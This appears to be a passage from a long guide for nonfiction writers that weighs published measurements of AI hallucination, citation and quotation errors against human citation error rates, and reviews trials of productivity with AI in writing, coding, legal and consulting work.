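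These rates don't carry over directly to an ordinary chapter, because Jackson and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and much of what a chapter contains is better known. If a model knew 95% of the facts in a chapter and guessed wrongly on 59% of the rest, matching GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate, only about 3% of the claims would be wrong.

The hallucination rate can also change with the questions. On the earlier question set, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15% for that model, so it got about 7.5% of all questions wrong. A month later, on the revised set, it got about 2% wrong. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell only from 51% to 50%. Whatever caused Argon's drop, a writer shouldn't treat its 4% hallucination rate as fixed.

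The subject also matters. Jackson and colleagues compared models in six fields in 2025, and the leading models across those fields came from three different companies. The best model for a chapter on contract law may therefore not be the best for one on anatomy.

At the 30% rate that Fan and colleagues found for the best model with web search, the chapter would contain 45 errors. Few chapters are as hard throughout as the questions in that study, but 30% is a better warning than 4% for a writer with an obscure subject and long sources.

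### From faulty answers to faulty claims

Tests that ask AI assistants about the news are closer to nonfiction writing, because the assistants must write a whole answer and attribute it to sources. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Professional journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, evaluated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

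EBU (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, which BBC/EBU define as something that could materially mislead the user. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Search Engine Journal reports that 81% had some issue when smaller faults are included.

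These percentages count answers, not claims. A long answer has more chances to contain an error than a short one, so 20% of answers can be faulty when a much smaller share of claims is wrong. If an answer contains n claims and errors occur independently, the share of claims that are wrong is

1 − (1 − share of faulty answers)^(1/n).

If 20% of answers are faulty and each answer contains ten claims, 2.2% of claims are wrong, or about 3.3 errors in the 150-claim chapter. With 20 claims per answer, 1.1% are wrong, or about 1.7 errors. Both estimates assume that errors don't cluster, and would be higher if they did. For example, if each faulty answer had two wrong claims out of ten, the rate would be 4% and the chapter would contain six errors.

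The 45% average also hides a large difference between products. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, while none of the other assistants exceeded 37%. Yet a year later two of Google's models had the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. The two results don't conflict, since the news study tested an older product on a different task and counted a different kind of error. They show why a writer should look for a test of the kind of error that matters most in the text, since a model that rarely guesses from memory may still credit a true statement to the wrong newspaper.

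The news figures are more than a year old, and Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* notes that they come from free consumer versions. A writer using a strong 2026 model should probably expect fewer errors of fact. The study gives less reason to expect fewer citation errors, because correct attribution requires the model to keep track of which source contained what, and sourcing was the most common problem even in answers to short questions.

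Any rate of unsupported citations also depends on how strictly the checker reads. If two checkers disagreed as often as those in the study by Fan and colleagues, then in a chapter with 150 cited claims, they would disagree on about 11. When someone reports that only 1% or 2% of a model's citations fail, a stricter checker might well have found several times as many.

### How often human authors get their sources wrong

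Texts written without AI also contain errors, and medicine has unusually good figures on this. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies in which researchers had compared about 32,000 citations with the sources. The paper uses "quotation" for any claim that an author attributes to a source, whether or not it repeats the source's exact words.

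They estimate that 16.9% of these claims were wrong in some way. About half of the errors were serious, meaning that the author badly misrepresented the source. In one early example, authors stated that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, citing sources that never mentioned the condition. Minor errors were things like writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes secondary citations, where an author cites a review for a finding that another paper first reported. Many writers of general nonfiction would not count those as errors.

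If all 150 claims in the chapter had citations and the author made errors at the average rate in these studies, about 25 citations would be wrong, about 12 of them seriously. But Baethge and Jergas calculate that the error rate in another study of the same kind could be anywhere from 5% to 46%, or about 8 to 69 citations in the chapter. More influential journals had slightly fewer errors, but the connection was weak.

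The method of counting alone can raise the estimated error rate by about half. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, estimated that 25.4% of citations were wrong. The drop to 16.9% in the later review came from a change in counting. Some studies had counted references rather than citations, and authors often cite the same reference more than once. When Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing citation counts and recalculated the result for the original 28 studies, they got 17.0%. They found no improvement since research on the subject began in the 1980s.

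These human error rates are not directly comparable with the AI rates. Most of the citations came from peer-reviewed articles, so authors, reviewers and editors had already missed the errors, whereas the AI tests measured uncorrected output. Lijo's measure of excess escaped errors avoids this problem because it counts only errors in finished work.

Whether to use AI still depends partly on the human error rate. A publisher who rejects AI because 5% of the AI's citations fail should first find out how many fail in the work it already publishes. If 8% do, an AI-assisted process that ends with 5% would be an improvement. But a writer who normally checks every citation against the source may have a rate far below the medical average, and 5% would then be a serious decline in accuracy.

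### Being right once and being right every time

A model's accuracy on a test is usually based on one try at each question, but to write a chapter without errors, it has to be right many times in a row. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder that is, using 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with one question and three close variants. Each model tried every question six times, without tools.

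The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, a run of 16 correct answers. The average for the five models was 85.8%. Differences between models grew over the whole run. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on runs of 16.

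The exact rates don't apply to prose. While writing the exam, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. On groups without images, the nine best models completed the full run 83% to 97% of the time. Even those questions tested skills such as sorting, counting and following instructions rather than knowledge of facts.

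The pattern of errors is more useful to a writer than the error rates. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on one try. If its errors were independent, it would complete a run of 16 about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors fell mostly on the same few questions. It was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions and right all four times on 97.5%, so when it got a question wrong, it usually got it wrong all four times.

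For such a model, regenerating an answer and comparing the two versions will expose few errors. Comparison works better with less consistent models. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on runs of 16 came from questions a model failed on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Agreement between two drafts is therefore weak evidence that both are correct.

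A model's failure on one question did little to predict whether it would fail a close variant. The 12 best models answered all four questions in a group correctly only 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points more often than they would have if failures on the questions were independent. In most groups with any failures, the failures were all on one question. A writer who checks a model's summary of one court case and finds it correct can't conclude that its summary of a similar case is correct too.

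Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, and the other three caused very few errors. This supports what Catalini and colleagues warn about, that a checking model may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the draft. A second model's agreement would have been weak evidence that an answer to that question was right, but a person could have settled it in about a minute by looking at the picture.

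### What clustered errors change

The formula for the chance of at least one error assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely in a chapter. Each question in Humanity's First Exam was a separate conversation. But in a chapter, the model writes each sentence based on the text before it, so a wrong date in the second paragraph can lead to a wrong age in the fifth and a wrong sequence of events on the next page.

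In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave twelve models problems together with a proposed answer from an outside source, such as a calculator that gave 137 for a sum whose answer is 127. The models were more likely to adopt a wrong answer if it was a mistake they tended to make anyway. In some tests they adopted nearly all the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. Kawada and Kellis did not test long drafts, but a model may likewise keep a plausible error that is already in its notes or sources.

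Clustering doesn't change the expected number of errors, but it changes how they are spread. Suppose the chapter uses 30 sources, with five claims from each. The model misreads 2% of sources so badly that all five claims are wrong, and it makes no other mistakes. The expected number of errors is still three, but the chance that the chapter contains any is 45%, compared with 95% if errors were independent. A chapter that does contain errors has 6.6 on average.

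If errors clustered by source like this, someone who tried the model on one or two chapters could easily get a false impression, because more than half of the chapters would have no errors and the next might have five or ten. But the errors would be easier to find, since checking one claim from each source would reveal every misread source with 30 checks instead of 150. Real errors won't cluster so neatly, but a checker who finds one wrong claim should check the other claims from the same source next.

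Unequal difficulty instead concentrates the expected errors in the harder claims. Suppose 120 of the claims are familiar facts with an error rate of 0.25%, and 30 are obscure details with an error rate of 9%. The average is again 2%, with three expected errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 96%, almost the same as before. But 2.7 of the three expected errors are among the 30 obscure claims. If the writer checks those 30 and corrects every error in them, the expected number left falls to 0.3 and the chance that any remain falls to 26%.

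The writer can divide the chapter's claims into groups and choose a published rate for each, which is probably better than applying one rate to the whole chapter. For expert details that the model supplied from memory, the range of about 4% to 22% in the AA-Omniscience table is a reasonable place to start. For claims with citations, the writer needs a rate from a test in which someone opened the sources. For familiar facts, any small rate the writer chooses is a guess.

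A writer's own records soon become more informative than any of these tests, because they cover the subject, model and instructions the writer actually uses. At first they give only a rough estimate. If a writer checks all 150 claims and finds three errors, the observed rate is 2%, but the model's true rate on such chapters could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 6%. That range assumes the errors are independent. If all three came from one misread source, they count as a single failure, and the true rate is even less certain.

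## Which kinds of work gain time after checking and which do not

To find out whether AI helps a writer finish sooner, someone has to time people doing the same kind of work with and without it, because an error rate alone doesn't show this. The most reliable way is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who may use the tool or which tasks they may use it for. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews such trials and reports productivity gains of roughly 20–60% in controlled settings and 15–30% in real workplaces.

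More than 70% of the experiments behind those ranges used simple, well-defined tasks. Which results apply to a given piece of work depends largely on how people check the output. They can judge some output by looking at it, test some by running it, and compare a summary with its source. Checking the rest requires new research or an expert.

### Wording and images

In the best-known writing trial, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professionals short writing tasks, including press releases, short reports and delicate emails. According to Lijo's summary of the main published trials, those who could use ChatGPT took 40% less time and got grades 18% higher. The tasks demanded little factual accuracy, since a reader can usually tell whether such a piece is clear and tactful without looking anything up.

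Some of the time saved in trials like this may also come from not checking. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that gains on simple tasks may reflect "passive pasting", in which people hand in the model's output unchanged. That does no harm in a polite email, but the time saved is a poor guide to how long a writer would take over a page of history, where the facts need checking.

Suppose a generated draft saves a writer 24 minutes, or 40%, on a piece that normally takes an hour. If the piece contains 20 checkable claims and each takes two minutes to look up, checking takes 40 minutes, which is more than the draft saved. A writer working unaided would also have to check some claims, but would have taken many of them straight from a source while writing. With a generated draft, the writer has to find those sources afterwards.

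Customer service also gains time after checking if the agent can judge a suggested reply by reading it. In a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025, restated in Lijo), less-skilled agents resolved 30% more cases per hour with an AI assistant, and the quality of their work rose. The most skilled agents gained little or nothing (see "Why some writers gain and others lose").

Images belong in this group only when they are decorative. A generated map or a labelled drawing of the heart contains factual claims, so someone has to check each label against a reliable source, as with a paragraph of text.

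### Code that people can run

Programmers can check some of their work by running it. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a basic web server in JavaScript and showed them the automatic tests it had to pass. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, took 55.8% less time than those without it. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 21% to 89%. Paradis and colleagues (2024) later measured a 21% speedup on a coding task in a trial inside a company.

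In the web server trial, tests showed in seconds whether the program worked, which was the main question. Few jobs have such a complete check. A test can confirm that a program returns the right total, but a colleague still has to judge whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. The trial's task was also a common exercise that probably resembled much of the model's training data, which may have made the tool look better than it would on other work.

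### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether the gains would hold in real projects. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

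Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, in nearly all cases, whether the developer could use AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 of them with AI allowed. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They logged the time each task took, including time spent on changes requested by a colleague who reviewed the code, and most recorded their screens.

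Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts expected even larger savings, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how the tool affected the time they took. This effect is hard to notice because someone who has finished a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. The developers logged each task, and Becker and colleagues found the difference by comparing the averages. A writer who relies on an overall impression can make the same error as the developers.

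Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. In the screen recordings, they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. For a 119-minute task, that would be about 11 minutes of review and cleanup and five of waiting, plus the time spent prompting.

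The developers' own expertise was another cause. They slowed down more on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help, and they reported that the AI lacked knowledge of the project that nobody had written down. The AI was also less helpful because the projects were large and complex. The fifth cause was over-optimism, since people who expect a tool to save time will keep using it even when it doesn't. Becker and colleagues stressed that AI might still save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

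The slowdown is less certain than it first appears, because the interval just included zero when Lijo re-analysed the data with a method meant for small groups of workers. Its size also depends on the measure used. The estimated increase was 19% for the time spent on a typical task and 24% for the developers' total hours. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so neither figure shows how often AI helped, and the data are consistent with it having saved time on anything from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The gap of about 40 percentage points between felt and measured speed is the more useful result today, because it concerns people's judgement, while the slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025.

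### Why the later estimates are probably too low

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. This time the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both intervals included zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

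METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the developers who benefited most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to join a trial that would take it away for half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand.

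Suppose AI cuts the time by 10% on half of a developer's work and by 50% on the other half. AI saves 30% overall, but if the developer submits only the first half to the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR therefore calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the improvement since early 2025, though it considers some improvement likely. It does not trust the 4% figure as a measure of how much AI helps programmers now.

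### Software tasks in late 2026

Tests of what models can do unaided have moved much faster than trials of people using them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results on the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, while the first developer trial was running. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

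A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, so the average saving is less than 27 hours. It can still be large if the failures are easy to spot. Suppose a person spends two hours prompting the model and checking its result, then does the whole job by hand whenever the model fails. The average is 2 + 0.5 × 27 = 15.5 hours, or 43% less than working unaided. If prompting and checking took 14 hours, the average would be 27.5 hours, and the person would save no time.

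METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot trial that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

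Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it didn't measure how much time either model saved. The task also had an unusually good check, because anyone can run the script and time it. Still, the result suggests that trials of AI tools go out of date quickly, since a change of model can make more difference than the entire gain in many of the earlier trials.

### When the checking falls to a colleague

A person who works faster with AI may pass more work to the next person. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for this effect in the records of 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them.

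After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more code updates for review. But the firms didn't complete significantly more of their planned work. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%, and Chen and Stratton found no sign that the individual jobs had become bigger. Reviewers had become the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the updates for revision.

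Jellyfish, which supplied the data, sells software for analysing engineering teams, but it checked the paper only for confidential information. Faros AI, which also sells such software, reports a similar pattern. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, Faros followed 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code update grew several times faster. The Faros data are weaker evidence than the study by Chen and Stratton because they have no comparison group and Faros benefits when firms worry about what they can't see.

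The first METR trial offers weak evidence of the same thing. Developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing each task after a colleague's review when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it was not. Lijo, who calculated these averages, notes that the difference could be due to chance.

Some people use the word "workslop" for AI output that looks finished but leaves the real work to the recipient. A magazine could produce it without anyone intending to. If four writers each file a third more articles and the magazine still has one editor, articles will wait longer for editing, or the editor will read them less carefully. Either way, the writers' records would show a gain. To find out whether the magazine has gained anything, its managers would have to count published articles and the corrections to them.

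### Comparing the output with a supplied document

The best evidence on this kind of work comes from trials of AI on legal tasks, which show how much the form of the output matters. Nielsen and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints to read, some with AI highlights and some with AI summaries. Highlights cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that summaries alone neither saved time nor improved the work.

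A likely reason is that highlights direct the reader to the original text, so reading a marked passage also checks it. A summary is new text, which the reader must either trust or check against the complaint. A writer with a long interview transcript may therefore save more time by asking the model to mark the relevant passages than by asking for a summary, provided that the passages it skips don't matter.

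The 2026 paper reports its own trial, on debt collection lawsuits. When a debtor doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but someone has to review the file first. Reviewers worked faster and more accurately with an AI tool that supported its output with highlights and citations. The paper suggests that this may be the first study of people using AI for a legal task to find significant and meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy.

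Drafting can also go faster when the writer has the necessary facts at hand. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 59 law students drafting assignments and found that GPT-4 saved them a lot of time while changing the quality of their work little or not at all. Tan and colleagues (2025) found that four lawyers saved substantial time checking whether datasets complied with their licences, but the test was so small, and didn't measure how accuracy changed, that it is little help in deciding whether to use a tool.

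A supplied document also makes omissions easier to catch. When a model summarises a single witness's testimony, anything it leaves out is in the transcript. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats some hallucination as unavoidable and describes a tool that points out missing facts and unsupported claims so that a person can look at those first.

Figures extracted from a document are even easier to check, because the checker only has to find the right line. A small Claude model made no errors in Lijo's 140 short briefs based on company reports. Few writers have sources as orderly as those reports, and a scanned letter or a table with ambiguous headings could lead to more mistakes.

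Translation is harder to classify. A bilingual editor can compare the two texts sentence by sentence, but many clients order a translation because they can't read one of the languages. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell by 20–50% on online freelance markets. Clients evidently find AI output good enough to pay fewer people for such work. The translations may still be inaccurate, since an error that the client can't see won't affect the decision to buy.

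### Analysis and research that need an expert

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) tested consultants with GPT-4, now an old model, on two kinds of work. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it were 25% faster, and their work scored at least 30% higher for quality. The researchers also chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting but that the model handled badly. The figures below come from Lijo's account of that task, except for the last column, which is the average time divided by the share of correct answers.

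| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Time per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% | 44.6 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% | 43.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% | 43.7 minutes |

The two groups with GPT-4 finished sooner but were on average 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The time per correct answer was almost the same in all three groups, so the consultants gained almost nothing from GPT-4, even before counting the harm from wrong answers. The group that had received advice on prompting was the fastest and the least accurate, which suggests that people can know how to use a tool without knowing when its answer is wrong.

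Both tasks looked like normal consulting work, so the consultants had little warning that GPT-4 would fail at one of them. A model from late 2026 might well solve that problem, but some tasks will still be just beyond each new model's ability, and users can't rely on recognising them in advance.

AI can also improve expert work while slowing it down. Goh and colleagues (2025) found that physicians took about two minutes longer per case with AI, but their reasoning scored 6.5% higher. A comparison of time alone would have counted against the tool. A writer may likewise decide that a model's objections to a chapter are worth an extra hour of work.

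Legal research resembles nonfiction writing because its answers depend on what the sources establish. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues found that leading commercial research tools gave hallucinated answers more than 17% of the time, even though the tools retrieved real legal documents before answering. In one of their examples, a Westlaw tool stated that the Supreme Court of Alaska had rejected damages for emotional harm after a misdiagnosis. That was the trial court's view, which the Supreme Court had reversed, and only someone who read the judgment would have noticed the error.

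These tools are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but lawyers were still complaining about the same kind of error in 2025. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had seen AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis cite cases that didn't support their claims. For instance, a tool might state that courts in Missouri are divided over temporary insanity and cite a case that doesn't show this. Another public defender asked ChatGPT to find a particular Washington State law. The first answer was wrong, but with some "babysitting" the lawyer found the right provision fairly quickly.

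The second lawyer had the easier check, because a lawyer can open a law and see at once whether it is the right one. Similarly, a writer can more easily check a model's answer about where a speech was published than its answer about what historians have concluded about the speech.

METR's latest tests suggest that models are still weaker at work that is hard to check, despite rapid progress in software. Alongside the coding tasks, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. One explanation in that report is that developers can train models by trial and error on coding and mathematics because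 a computer can mark the answers, but nobody can easily mark the choice of a research question. If so, models improve most slowly at the work that is hardest for users to check.

### What workers report about their own time

Surveys cover far more jobs than trials do. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), Suh and Oh, two researchers at the Bank of Korea, surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week reported that it had reduced their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Roughly half of the users reported almost no change, a minority reported saving more than 20%, and a few reported that their work took longer.

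This small figure is consistent with the large gains in trials. A tool that cuts the time for a task by 40% will cut a working week by only 4% if that task takes up a tenth of the week. Suh and Oh found the largest savings in problem-solving and data analysis, at 11.8%, and in preparing educational materials, at 9.8%. The few tasks on which people lost time mainly involved physical coordination or dealing with customer complaints.

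Workers who reported saving more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly used the saved time to rest during the working day. That is plausible, and would benefit the workers, but workers estimated both numbers from memory, and random errors in such estimates also push a correlation toward zero.

People who use AI heavily report much larger gains. METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the difference is that AI makes it quick to do things that were hardly worth doing before. A researcher may build an elaborate data display in an hour instead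 of a week, but would never have spent a week on it.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Public results were available for two of them, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's trial was measuring a slowdown among experienced developers at about that time. The groups and the questions differed, so this isn't a direct contradiction. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

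Companies that sell AI also publish their employees' estimates. *Vibe Coding* notes that Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that its engineers estimated a large gain and completed more code updates per person. The count of updates doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it doesn't measure productivity, because an engineer can divide the same work into more updates, and some updates may need repair later.

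A more basic limit of self-reports is that people can't report mistakes they never noticed, and they seldom know how long an editor spent correcting their work. Someone who receives poor work can describe the time lost to it, but may not know whether AI caused the problem. A survey can still show where people feel that AI helps, which may help a manager choose what to test.

### The evidence by kind of work

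The confidence column below rates how well each result can guide a decision in late 2026. A sound trial can still get a low rating if it is old, because the tools have changed so much since then.

| Kind of work | How people check it | Measured effect | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, press releases and other short writing | Reading it | 40% less time, grades 18% higher (Noy and Zhang) | 2023 | High that AI saves time; low for texts with many facts |
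| A small program with tests supplied | Running the tests | 56% less time (Peng and colleagues) | 2023 | High that AI saves time; low for the exact size |
| Changes to a large, familiar software project | Tests and a colleague's review | 19% more time (Becker and colleagues) | Early 2025 | Low, because the tools are out of date |
| Changes to established software projects, with newer tools | Tests and a colleague's review | 18% less time for returning developers, 4% less for new ones; both intervals include zero (METR) | From August 2025 | Low; probably an underestimate |
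| Making a script run faster | Running it | 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6 (METR) | 2026 | Moderate for the difference between models; none for the gain over unaided work |
| A firm's completed software work | Colleagues' review | No significant increase (Chen and Stratton) | 2021 to March 2026 | Moderate |
| Reading legal complaints | Comparing with the complaint | 30% less time with highlights, no gain from summaries alone (Nielsen and colleagues) | 2024 | Moderate |
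| Reviewing default judgments | Comparing with the case file | Faster and more accurate (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*) | 2026 | Moderate; one trial of a specialised tool |
| Consulting tasks that suit the model | Expert judgement | 25% less time, better quality (Dell'Acqua and colleagues) | Published 2026, with GPT-4 | Moderate |
| A consulting task chosen to defeat the model | Expert judgement | 18–30% less time, 14–25 points fewer correct answers (Dell'Acqua and colleagues) | Published 2026, with GPT-4 | High that such tasks exist; low for which ones they are now |
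| Physicians' reasoning about cases | Expert judgement | Two minutes more per case, scores 6.5% higher (Goh and colleagues) | 2025 | Moderate |
| Legal research | Reading the cases | Hallucinated answers more than 17% of the time; time saved not measured (Magesh and colleagues) | 2024 | Low for today's error rate; high that someone must read the cases |
| Answers to research questions | Reading the sources | About an hour of checking per answer; no comparison with unaided work (Fan and colleagues) | 2026 | Low for time saved; moderate for checking cost |

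## Using a model to find sources, quotations and facts

Before drafting, a nonfiction writer can use a model to help find sources, work out what they contain, take facts from them and choose quotations. The writer can usually check a suggested source in a minute by opening it, but checking a quotation that the model supplies from memory can take days and still end without an answer.

### Finding sources

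A search engine works best for people who already know the right words, and a model can supply those words. Someone can ask a model why a town flooded more often after farmers drained the marshes upstream, and get the terms hydrologists use, the names of a few people who study the problem and a list of papers to start with.

If five of the 20 papers on the list don't exist, and checking each paper takes a minute, the writer wastes five minutes. The other 15 have to be opened anyway before they can be used, so a high rate of fabrication is tolerable at this stage. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they produced. Tools with web search have done better, fabricating 3–13% of web addresses in the test of commercial models described earlier.

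The writer has to open the work itself, because an entry in a search index is no longer good evidence that a paper exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that match no real publication and appear only because other papers cite them.

In the European broadcasters' 2025 test, 69% of the AI assistants' answers had no serious sourcing problem. An assistant with that record is useful to a writer who wants leads and will open each one, but it is not good enough for a writer who wants to copy the attribution into an article without checking it.

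Opening the suggested sources doesn't show what the model left out. Zhao and colleagues examined the real references in papers that also contained invented ones. These real references tended to be by authors who had published more and were cited more often than those in the reference lists of similar papers. The evidence is only suggestive, since nobody knows which of the real references came from a model. If models do favor prominent authors, a writer who relies on a model may never see the unpublished dissertation or parish history that has the best account of the flood.

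### Summaries and extracted facts

Summaries are most useful for deciding what to read. If a model summarises 30 reports and the writer reads the six that sound relevant, a wrong summary of one of the six does little harm, because the writer will notice the mistake when reading the report. But if the summary of one of the other 24 is wrong, the writer may miss a good source.

A summary that replaces the reading is much harder to check. Nothing in its text shows whether it is fair, so someone has to read the whole book to find out, and by then the summary has saved no time.

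Columbia Journalism Review reports that 15 of the 53 posts in the veteran journalist Peter Vandermeersch's online newsletter contained quotations that were AI-generated or otherwise fabricated. Vandermeersch said he had used AI tools to summarise reports, trusted the summaries, and presented as quotations words that he should have presented as paraphrase. Another reporter discovered the fabrications after searching for the quotations and failing to find them anywhere else.

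Extracting facts from a document is safer, because the writer can ask for one fact at a time and where it appears. A writer who asks how many people a mill employed in 1911 should also ask for the page and the exact sentence, then search the document for that sentence. If this takes one minute per fact instead of five, checking 40 facts takes 40 minutes instead of more than three hours.

A writer checking a figure has to read enough of the surrounding text to know what it includes, because the sentence alone may not make this clear. A company's history might give a figure of 600 workers, for example, and mention only in a footnote or the previous paragraph that this includes a second mill across the river.

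A document may also lack the fact, and a model may then supply a number from its training. The instructions should give it another option, such as answering "not in this document". A similar instruction made the small models in Moon's tests decline far more questions. Some of those questions may have had answers, so a writer who gets this reply about an important fact should still look for it.

### Quotations

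The risk of asking a model for quotations depends on whether it has been given the original text. If the writer has supplied an interview transcript, searching it for a few consecutive words from each suggested quotation will show within seconds whether the speaker said them. The search is necessary even though the model has the transcript. The media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum told Lasica (2026), in *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room*, that he would give ChatGPT a transcript, ask for five good quotes and get some that weren't in it.

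Without a supplied text or a search, the model writes the quotation from memory. If it names a book, the writer can search an electronic copy. If it names only a person who has written five books and given hundreds of interviews, searching may never establish whether the quotation is real. The writer then has to cut the quotation unless the person can confirm it.

Asking a model for an interview or chapter where the person discusses the subject is much quicker than asking it for a quotation and then tracing the quotation to its source. The writer reads the suggested text, chooses a quotation and copies it.

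### Finding support for any premise

Writers often ask a model for evidence that supports a particular claim. A writer who asks for studies showing that phones have made children read less will probably get some, because most disputed claims have some published support. Suppose there are 40 studies on the question and eight support the claim. The model could summarise those eight accurately, but a chapter that relied only on them would still mislead its readers.

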